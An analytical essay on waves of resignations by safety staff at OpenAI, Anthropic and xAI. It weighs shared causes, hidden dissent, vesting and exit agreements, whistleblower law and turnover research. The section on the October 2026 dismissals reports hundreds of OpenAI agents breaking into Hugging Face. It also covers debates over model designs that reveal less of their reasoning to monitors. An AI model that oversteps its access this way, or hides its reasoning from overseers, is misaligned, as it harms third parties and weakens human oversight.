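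Two of the leavers explained their reasons in some detail. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for "quite some time" before reaching a breaking point, as Fortune (2024) reported, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He also told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. He suspected the others had left for similar reasons, but said he could not speak for all of them.

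These complaints concern conditions that many safety staff shared, and staff had also seen the same events. Three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats in the November 2023 crisis. Sam Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to Transformer, The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

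The crisis could have been the main cause even though the exits were spread over the following nine months, because people take different amounts of time to act on the same news. Kokotajlo had begun to think about leaving before November 2023, didn't leave until April, and told Goldman he regretted not going sooner. If a dozen colleagues each delayed by a different amount, perhaps to finish a project or find another job, their exits would look like a slow spread from person to person even if none had influenced another.

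This explanation fits the end of the Superalignment team less well. On 17 May 2024, in the week that the team's two leaders resigned, OpenAI said it was closing the team and "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who remained had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. The company also set up a safety and security committee that month.

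The closure was a shared event for the team's remaining members, like a merger or a pay cut. Anyone who left in the summer because the team no longer existed was reacting to a company decision. But OpenAI might have kept the team if the team's leaders had stayed. If so, the leaders' exits helped cause the later ones, even if, as Kokotajlo said, nobody coordinated them.

### Three companies in one day

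Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was Monday 9 February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same day. That night Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, announced that he was leaving, and another co-founder, Jimmy Ba, followed within 24 hours.

Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team since its launch in 2025. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprints his letter to colleagues. He wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he had repeatedly seen, in himself, at Anthropic and in society at large, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He criticised no particular decision or product, praised his colleagues warmly, and said he had achieved what he wanted there. He hoped to take a poetry degree and spend more time on facilitation and coaching. Safety was part of his motive, but the letter reads at least as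 much like a change of career as a protest. It also gave his leaving date in advance, so he had decided to go before that Monday's other departures.

Hitzig resigned over a more specific complaint, that OpenAI had begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there helping to guide its safety policies and shape how it built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She accepted that models are expensive to run and that advertising can help pay for them. But she worried that a company selling advertisements could manipulate people using what they had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* explains. This is a safety motive in the broad sense of protecting users from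 harm, though it has little to do with Kokotajlo's fear of losing control of AI.

NBC News' *Musk addresses wave of departures from xAI* reports that, besides the co-founders, at least seven xAI employees had announced their exits since the start of the year. The table gives the reasons of the five departing staff who said the most about themselves in public. Most of the reasons come from NBC News, and the farewell words of Wu and Ba come from PCMag's *Elon Musk's xAI Is Having Trouble Holding on to Cofounders*.

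| Person | Position at xAI | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Yang | Co-founder | Lyme disease |
| Tony Wu | Co-founder, led the reasoning team | Time for his "next chapter"; a small team with AI can "move mountains" |
| Jimmy Ba | Co-founder, led research and safety | Time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture" |
| Vahid Kazemi | Technical staff | 12-hour days; all AI labs are building the same thing, "and it's boring" |
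| Shayan Salehian | Technical staff, over seven years at Musk's companies | Starting "something new" |

None of the five gave safety as a reason for leaving. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) reports that Ba predicted AI systems able to improve themselves would probably be running within a year. This was the closest any of them came to the subject, but he presented it as an exciting prospect. His resignation followed tensions within the technical team over demands to improve the models' performance, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026).

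Other former employees did complain about safety, but they spoke anonymously. One told The Verge that many people at xAI had become disillusioned with the company's lack of safety standards and the sexual content that its chatbot, Grok, produced. Another said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The former employees also complained that xAI was stuck catching up with its competitors. It is unclear how many left over safety and how many disliked xAI's approach to it but left for other reasons.

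Polite farewells are weak evidence too. Someone who has just become a SpaceX shareholder and may soon want investors' money for a new company has good reason not to criticise Elon Musk in public. Ba and Wu may have had worries they kept to themselves.

### The merger as a shared cause

The xAI exits have a more plausible common cause than the departures from OpenAI or Anthropic that month. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, a week before Wu's announcement. *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says* (Wang, 2026) reports that shareholders received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and that some executives could take $75.46 a share in cash instead.

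The merger gave people several reasons to leave at once. The Decoder reports that some of those who left used money from the merger to start companies. Entrepreneur's *Half of Elon Musk’s xAI Founding Team Has Now Left the Company* points out that AI start-ups were finding it easy to raise money at the time, so a founder expecting a windfall could sensibly leave then, even on good terms. Staff who stayed could expect the value of their shares to grow more slowly. Kazemi told NBC News that a lot of people had realised xAI would no longer be the high-growth company they had expected, because a small AI lab can grow much faster than "a trillion-dollar space company".

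Kazemi resigned a week before the companies announced the merger but didn't announce his exit until afterwards. Anyone who dated the exits by posts on X would have counted him among those who reacted to the merger. He said he had expected xAI to merge with Tesla, which may have contributed to his decision, but his complaints about boredom and long hours would have been the same without any merger.

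Some of the others may not have left by choice. Musk said that a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution" had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", but he did not say which exits were voluntary, according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*. He also told staff that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones, according to Fortune (2026). That may be true, but it is also a convenient explanation for a chief executive to give when people are leaving.

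Turnover at Musk's companies is normally high. In *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, Wayt describes Musk as an extremely demanding boss who either fires people or makes them miserable enough to quit, and notes that a senior Tesla executive was leaving in the same week. When people leave often, several are more likely to leave together by chance, so the 15% in the calculation above is probably too low for xAI.

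Musk recruited 11 co-founders for xAI. Three had left by the end of 2025, and the other eight left in the first three months of 2026, the last of them on 27 March, according to The Next Web. One of the eight, Yang, left because of an illness that had nothing to do with the merger, but it is hard to believe that the other seven exits were independent.

The merger could be a common cause of all seven exits, because it affected every co-founder. Further bad news came on 13 March, when Musk admitted that xAI's coding tools could not compete and that the company had not been "built right the first time around". But only Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen were still there by about then, so the admission came too late to explain most of the exits. The exits could also have been a run, because the last two co-founders had far fewer of their original colleagues to stay for. The dates fit both explanations,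 and neither Kroiss nor Nordeen appears to have said publicly which is right.

### One headline for several motives

Entrepreneur reported that week's departures under a headline about researchers warning that "The World Is in Peril", which was Sharma's phrase. The article said that people leaving all three companies were raising concerns about safety, ethics and haste. Hitzig did raise a concern of this kind, but Wu and Ba did not in their farewells. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, grouped the exits more carefully, naming only OpenAI and Anthropic in the headline.

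Reporters also left out people whose reasons made a less interesting story. Hawley reports that Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur left Anthropic in the same few weeks to "start something new". Dylan Scandinaro, who moved to OpenAI, wrote that AI could cause "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". So he had a safety motive for leaving, but he went to a competitor, where he thought there was a lot of work to do. Of the four people who had left Anthropic, only Sharma had said anything that sounded like criticism of the company.

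Public attention is just as uneven. Sharma's post received roughly a million views in its first 48 hours and Leike's 6.1 million in all, while Jacob Coxon's in September 2026 passed 100 million within days, according to Fortune (2026). A widely read resignation can lead reporters to look for others to group with it, including some that might otherwise have gone unreported. Which resignations readers see as a cluster therefore depends partly on how widely known one of them became.

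Sharma and Hitzig worked for different companies, and advertisements in ChatGPT gave nobody at Anthropic a reason to resign. Every AI developer is always under commercial pressure, so that pressure cannot explain why the two left on the same Monday, even if both were reacting to it. Sharma did write of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", but one could attribute almost any pair of exits to commercial pressure. The merger is a much better example of a shared cause, because it has a date and identifies in advance who should have been more likely to leave. Coincidence is enough to explain the timing of Sharma's and Hitzig's exits, since the invented figures produce three exits within a week several times a year.

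### When leavers point to other leavers

People who say they left because a colleague did are a problem for this view. When a researcher would have stayed if her colleague had, no shared event fully explains her exit.

Hardly anyone in these two waves said publicly that they left because others had. Kokotajlo came closest when he told Goldman that the removal of the three safety-minded directors in 2023 "sort of sealed the deal" and that there was no turning back. This can be read as a reaction to the directors' departure, since he had lost three allies at the top of the company. But they lost their seats in a public crisis that every employee followed, so it can equally be read as a reaction to a shared event. He had also already been thinking of leaving.

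xAI provides a clearer case of departures that depended on one another. One former employee said he was launching an AI infrastructure company, Nuraline, with other people who had left, according to The Verge's report *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. The merger may have given all of them the money and opportunity to leave. But people who plan a company together usually need one another to go through with it, and some of them might have stayed if the others had.

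The lack of such statements elsewhere doesn't prove much. Someone who resigns publicly would usually rather cite a principle or a new project than admit to following a friend, and may not know how much the friend's exit influenced them.

Defenders of the common-cause view could reply that a colleague's resignation often matters because of the news it brings. When Leike wrote that his team had been short of computing power, employees in other parts of OpenAI may have learned this for the first time, and they might have reacted the same way to a leaked memo. But nobody had leaked such a memo, so any employees who first learned of the shortage from Leike did so because he resigned.

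## The view that too few people leave: contracts, shares and fear

When Jan Leike resigned in 2024, he said publicly that his team was short of computing power. Others who see problems at an AI developer never resign, or resign without explaining why. Wiblin wants more staff to object openly and, in some cases, to quit and speak in public. On this view, the people in a reported exodus are exceptions, because many more share their worries but stay and keep quiet.

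Their silence matters because outsiders have few other ways to learn what happens inside these companies. In a June 2024 letter quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), a group of current and former AI researchers complained that developers had "only weak obligations" to share what they knew with governments and none to share it with civil society. New laws have since required some disclosure, but staff still see far more than any company publishes.

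It is easier to show that leaving and speaking out are expensive than to show how many people would do either if they were free to.

### Doubts that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran studied how a population can look content until shortly before it revolts. He argues, most fully in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), that people falsify their preferences by publicly supporting things they privately dislike, because they expect punishment or disapproval if they are honest. Since each person sees only what the others show, someone in a team full of doubters can believe that nobody else has doubts.

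Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) applies this to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. Kuran reports that a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier, and 76% said it had completely surprised them.

In Kuran's account, hiding a belief is uncomfortable, while voicing it brings a penalty that usually shrinks as more people voice it. A simple version is that a person with discomfort *d* speaks up if

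*d* > *P*(1 − *s*),

where *s* is the share of the team that has already spoken and *P* is the penalty for speaking alone. Suppose ten researchers all have doubts, and their discomforts are 90, 82, 74 and so on down to 18. If *P* is 100, even the most uncomfortable of them keeps quiet, and the team looks content. If *P* falls to 89, that person speaks. The penalty for the next person is then about 80, less than that person's discomfort of 82, and the process continues until all ten have spoken. Cutting the penalty by 11% has taken the team from silence to unanimity, although nobody has changed their mind.

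Kuran's model uses the same arithmetic as Granovetter's, because each person's discomfort and the penalty for speaking together set a threshold. Kuran also explains why nobody can see these thresholds. His account implies that a company or a legislature can shift all the thresholds at once by making it safer or more dangerous to speak.

The theory is hard to test because contented people are silent too, and many AI researchers presumably stay because they like the work and think it does good. Social pressure can also make people speak, and may have led some people to sign the OpenAI letter of November 2023. Better evidence would come from comparing what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names, or what they say before and after a penalty for speaking is removed.

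### What each restriction forbids

Many of the penalties for leaving or speaking are written into contracts or law.

| Restriction | What it prevents | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Vesting | Nothing directly, but a leaver loses shares not yet earned | The company, by issuing no more shares |
| Forfeiture or blocked sale of vested shares | Leaving on bad terms with one's earnings intact | The company, if its share plan gives it the power; the leaver would have to sue |
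| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticism, even if it is true and uses only public facts | The company, in court or arbitration |
| Confidentiality agreement | Passing on information the company has not published | The company, by dismissal or in court; prosecutors, if someone steals trade secrets |
| Notice period | Leaving at once | The company, though courts will not normally force anyone to work |
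| Non-compete clause | Working for a competitor for a set time | A court, where the law allows such clauses |
| Work visa | Remaining in the country without an employer to sponsor the visa | The government |

Non-compete clauses are void in California, even if they were signed elsewhere, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign and immediately join a competitor. British courts enforce a clause if it is no broader than the employer's legitimate interests require. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had kept some staff from joining competitors for up to a year while continuing to pay them. Such clauses hinder people who want to do safety work for another developer, but not those who want to leave the industry and criticise it.

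Visas have nearly the opposite effect. A foreign researcher on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, normally has 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. A competitor can often arrange a transfer in that time, but a researcher who wanted to spend a year in America writing about what she had seen would find it much harder to stay.

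Most American employees can quit without notice. Senior staff in Britain often owe three months' notice, and their employer can make them spend it at home, away from colleagues and documents. People who resign together may finish months apart if their notice periods differ, so a joint exit can look like several unrelated ones.

### The price of one more month

Suppose $250,000 worth of an employee's shares vest at the end of each quarter. If she resigns a month before the quarter ends, she loses the whole $250,000, but she keeps the shares if she waits until the day after they vest. In effect, the company pays her $250,000 on top of her salary to stay for that last month.

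Whether she waits for the next vesting date depends on how much she wants to leave and how far away the date is. Let *D* be the amount she would give up to leave one month sooner, after allowing for her salary and her next job, and let *m* be the number of months until that date. She waits if *D* × *m* is less than $250,000. For example, if *D* is $100,000, she waits if the date is less than two and a half months away.

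Suppose that twelve employees with the same *D* lose faith in the company at evenly spaced moments during the quarter. The two who lose faith in the first half-month leave immediately. The other ten wait a little over five weeks on average, and then all leave just after the vesting date. To outsiders, their ten separate decisions would look like a joint exit.

If *D* is $80,000 instead, nobody leaves. Even just after a vesting date, three more months in the job would cost each of them $240,000, less than the next instalment is worth. The same is true every quarter, so vesting can keep some unhappy employees for as long as the instalments continue. This supports the view that too few people leave.

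Real vesting dates may bunch exits less than this. Some companies use the same few dates for everyone, but others count from the day a person joined. A competitor may also compensate a recruit for the shares she gives up, so she has no reason to wait. A university or charity can rarely afford that, so vesting holds back people who want to leave the industry more than people who want to move within it. Someone who feels strongly enough may leave anyway, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested.

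Tender offers and lock-ups affect people whose shares have vested but who cannot yet sell them. These people would keep their shares if they resigned, but they may still wait until just after a sale to leave. They may need the cash to live on without a salary, and at a private company they may fear that the next tender offer will exclude former staff. Anthropic's main lock-up ends around May 2027, so a cluster of resignations then would be weak evidence of alarm about safety. Developers do not publish resignation dates next to vesting dates, so outsiders cannot measure this clustering.

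### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that had no end date and forbade them to reveal that it existed. According to the exit papers, anyone who did not sign within 60 days could lose equity that had already vested. OpenAI's staff then held units that entitled them to part of the profits and worked much like shares. The company's documents also let it exclude former employees from tender offers, which could have made their units almost worthless for years.

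These terms paid people to leave quietly but did not stop anyone from leaving. Because of the secrecy clause, employees might not learn what they would lose by speaking out until they had resigned. Silence from someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that the person had no complaints.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign the agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He said this was about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would take that risk, and those who signed promised not to explain their decision.

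OpenAI retreated within about a week of Piper's first article. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never cancelled anybody's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained these powers and that Altman had signed, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the retreat and say the law offered little protection.

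Jacob Hilton, who had left a year earlier, was one of the people released. He wrote that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. On 4 June 2024, he, Kokotajlo and 11 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed in full. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind.

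The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, and to let staff report such concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Their most controversial request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting have failed. Companies would then have to tolerate some breaches of confidentiality when an employee judges that the other ways have failed.

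All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The company had already dropped the clause for departing staff, so they were probably afraid of something else, such as losing their jobs or their managers' trust. This is about as close as the public record comes to an example of Kuran's hidden preferences, because their colleagues could not tell who had these doubts.

Releasing former employees from the clause was also a rough test of how much criticism it had prevented. Hilton's account shows that it had kept at least one person from speaking out. But most former employees did not start criticising OpenAI after they were released. Some may have feared for their next job, and others may have had no serious complaint.

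### What the law protects

California's law on the most advanced AI systems, SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of these systems to punish employees for reporting dangers, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most safety staff but not, for example, a salesperson who notices something alarming. The law protects their reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who manages them or has the power to investigate. It does not extend this protection to reports made to journalists or independent safety organisations.

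SB 53 protects a safety warning only if the risk is "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee can also report that the company has violated SB 53 itself. If she shows in court that her report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

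A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It goes further than SB 53 by protecting contractors and former employees, and by letting people go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But it covers only suspected breaches of law, however dangerous the system is, and it probably does little for a researcher in San Francisco or London.

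No American federal law specifically protects AI staff. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect contractors and current and former employees, but would not pay rewards. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November.

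According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and a member must introduce it again.

Federal legislation could also weaken existing protection. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, came from a package that would have replaced state safety laws for the most advanced AI, including California's, with federal rules. Lau and colleagues report that by December the bill's Democratic co-author was reworking it to override only less stringent state laws.

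Even under a good law, an employee still has to prove retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that staff who remain take this as a warning. They may be right about the warning even if OpenAI's stated reason was the real one, because her colleagues cannot see the evidence.

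### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang is better documented, but the reason is still disputed. In a security failure in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI allowed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to conduct a limited investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, to help interpret the agents' logs.

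Korbak, Balesni and Wang were also arguing inside OpenAI about how future models should be built. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, and safety researchers read it to learn why a model did something. That summer, staff at AI companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid moving to such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

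On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff asked the three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on the Signal app to disappear. A week later, the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

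The three report being given different reasons. Korbak wrote that the company told him, verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says that investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, and that OpenAI's leaders gave his disappearing messages as one reason. Wang says she was told it was because she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which makes it less clear what Wang had done wrong.

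In their open letter, published on 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators. They also denied being the source for The Information and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what was in the letter, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give the specific reasons.

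Nobody has publicly shown who gave The Information its story. All three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The Signal messages were set to disappear, which removed evidence that might have implicated or cleared the researchers. Korbak calls this setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

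OpenAI's motive is just as uncertain. Wiblin thinks its explanations were probably pretexts, because they were weak and because they differed even though the company fired all three researchers at the same moment. But a single leak inquiry could have turned up a different breach by each person. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni first said the three were punished for putting safety first, but later said part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

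SB 53 might not help the three even if Korbak's account is correct. Talking to METR is not obviously a protected report, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's management. Their complaints to executives and a board member are more likely to count, but only if the complaints contributed to their dismissal and the three had good reason to believe that the danger was catastrophic.

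The Free Press Journal reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner also disputed his dismissal in April 2024, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In both cases, the company and the researchers disagreed about what a safety researcher may discuss with outsiders.

### The case for confidentiality

AI developers have good reasons to be strict about this. The design of a leading model is worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments, and American law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. OpenAI had another reason to be nervous. The Free Press Journal reports that, weeks before the dismissals became public, a man was arrested for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company.

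Confidentiality can also help safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report confused, but worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a technique makes models both stronger and harder to monitor, leaking its details would help competitors copy it, which Balesni's proposal was meant to prevent.

Outside auditors also depend on confidentiality, because companies will admit only auditors they trust not to leak. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, except to model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak. A leak could make developers less willing to sign such agreements, which would hurt people who want more outside scrutiny.

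These arguments justify keeping technical details secret, but they don't justify non-disparagement agreements, which can forbid criticism that reveals no secret. They also don't justify leaving staff unsure which contacts are allowed. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors. Clear rules would also help companies, because they could cite the specific rule an employee had broken.

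Twenty House Democrats took up the case on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models months before the Hugging Face break-in. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the two employees did speak up, and the executives did not act on their warning.

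Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, and he is a party to the dispute. OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day, often very critically. Both could be true, since people may argue freely with their managers and still avoid outsiders. Wang worries in particular that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really going on. If so, even an auditor working inside the company could miss what its staff know.

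## Whether one departure makes the next more likely

When someone resigns over safety, colleagues with similar doubts may follow, start to speak openly, or carry on as before. Only the first could be a run, and those colleagues might have left anyway.

### The reflection problem

It is hard to tell whether one departure makes the next more likely. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), the economist Charles Manski compared the general problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knows nothing about optics cannot tell whether the image causes the person's movements or copies them.

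Colleagues who leave together may have influenced one another. They may also have been alike from the start, since people who worry about AI choose safety teams and would probably quit over similar things. Or the same bad news may have reached all of them. Manski called the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem, and showed that data on who behaved alike is usually not enough to do it.

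A small calculation shows why. Let *a* be the chance that a team member would leave if nobody else did, and suppose this chance rises by β times the share of the team that leaves. The expected share of leavers, *y*, is then *a* + β*y*, which gives

*y* = *a* / (1 − β).

If 40% of a team leaves, the figure is consistent with *a* = 0.4 and β = 0, which would mean that nobody influenced anybody. It is equally consistent with *a* = 0.1 and β = 0.75, which would mean that three quarters of the exits would not have happened without the others. Counting the exits more carefully does not help tell these explanations apart, because both pairs of values predict the same number.

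Exact dates help a little in judging whether one departure prompted another. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) dates the exit of Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, to 14 May 2024, the day Ilya Sutskever resigned, and quotes her as sharing other leavers' concerns. Krueger wrote at the time that she had decided independently and had resigned a few hours before hearing about Sutskever and Jan Leike, although the timing makes it look as if she followed others. The date on which a person decides or gives notice is more useful, but outsiders seldom know it. Even that date can mislead, because people sometimes leave when they expect a friend to go soon.

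Team membership also helps show whether one departure prompts another. If people influence one another, exits should spread faster within a leaver's team than among people doing similar work elsewhere in the company. But teammates also share a manager and a budget, which could lead several of them to leave even if none influenced the others.

The best evidence comes from an outside event that removes one person and affects nobody else, such as an illness or a spouse's new job abroad. Suppose such an event removes one member of a team of eleven with the figures above. Each of the other ten still has a 40% chance of leaving if β is 0, but about a 54% chance if β is 0.75. Greg Yang's illness, which took him out of xAI in early 2026, was nearly such an event, but the merger with SpaceX affected the same colleagues in the same few months.

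### What studies of staff turnover have found

The standard work on the subject is *Turnover Contagion* by Will Felps, Terence Mitchell and colleagues (2009). They studied 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a national hospitality company. They asked employees how strongly they were tied to their jobs and whether they were looking for other work, then checked who quit. People were more likely to quit if their co-workers had weak ties to their jobs or were job-hunting, even after the researchers controlled for each person's own attitudes and other features of the group.

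This is evidence that colleagues influence whether people leave, but it concerns colleagues who were looking for jobs more than colleagues who had left. It also only partly avoids Manski's problem, because a bad manager or a new employer nearby could lead a whole branch to look for other jobs, and the researchers could control only for the influences they had measured.

A later meta-analysis by Angela Heavey, Jacob Holwerda and John Hausknecht (2013) pooled 694 effect sizes from 82 studies of turnover in whole units and organisations. Measures of how closely staff were tied to their jobs were among the more consistent predictors of turnover, along with pay and other investments in staff. That agrees with Felps and colleagues, but pooling correlations does not make them evidence that employees influence one another's decisions to leave, because the same flaw could affect all 82 studies.

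*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2022), by Simon Jäger, Jörg Heining and Nathan Lazarus, came much closer to the ideal test. It used German records to follow firms after 34,000 unexpected worker deaths. On average, the remaining workers' pay rose and they became more likely to stay. Employers probably raised pay to keep them because the worker who died was hard to replace, and AI developers have the money to do the same.

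However, staff learn nothing about their employer from a colleague's death. If illness had forced Leike out of OpenAI, his team would have lost a powerful ally, but nobody would have read that the team was short of computing power. The German result therefore counts against the idea that losing a colleague by itself leads others to leave, but it doesn't show whether a resignation in protest does.

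Bank clerks and hotel staff are poor stand-ins for AI researchers. They have few unvested shares to lose and can often find a similar job nearby, so they can follow a colleague quickly. Researchers have more to lose by leaving but also get more offers, and a team of ten may depend heavily on one person. *Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) examined the early deaths of 112 eminent life scientists and found that their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Losing a leading colleague therefore seems to harm the work of the researchers who remain, but the study did not address whether it makes them leave.

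### Company directors after #MeToo

Researchers sometimes want to measure the shared shock itself. *Reputation, Exposure, and Exit* (Baharad, Eckstein and colleagues, 2026) examines resignations from American company boards after October 2017, when newspapers revealed the film producer Harvey Weinstein's record of sexual abuse and the #MeToo movement grew rapidly. Every public company faced more scrutiny, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

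Listed American companies must file a notice when a director or senior officer leaves. The researchers used the number of these filings before the scandal to measure each company's sensitivity to scrutiny. After October 2017, mostly in the immediate aftermath, departures increased more at companies with more of these earlier filings.

In their model, a director compares staying with resigning, whose value they set at zero. The value of staying in period *t* is

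*V*ₜ = max{0, *u*ₜ + δ*E*[*V*ₜ₊₁]},

where *u*ₜ is the present benefit of the seat, δ discounts the future, and *E*[*V*ₜ₊₁] is what the director expects the seat to be worth next period. Bad news about the future can therefore make someone resign today even though nothing at their own company has changed.

The study is better evidence that departures share causes than that one departure leads to another. Baharad and colleagues also report that interactions within boards amplified the effect, but directors of one company face the same lawsuits and reporters, so Manski's problem applies fully to that claim. The filings also do not normally give reasons for departures. A company that had filed many notices before 2017 may already have been changing its leadership, although the researchers tried to account for this by measuring changes in departures instead of their level.

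Like a safety team, a board is small and its members care about their reputations. But directors work part-time and usually have other income, so they can react to a scandal within weeks. Researchers waiting for shares to vest would probably react more slowly.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for about three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. His job had been to make models more capable, though some newspapers counted him among departing safety researchers.

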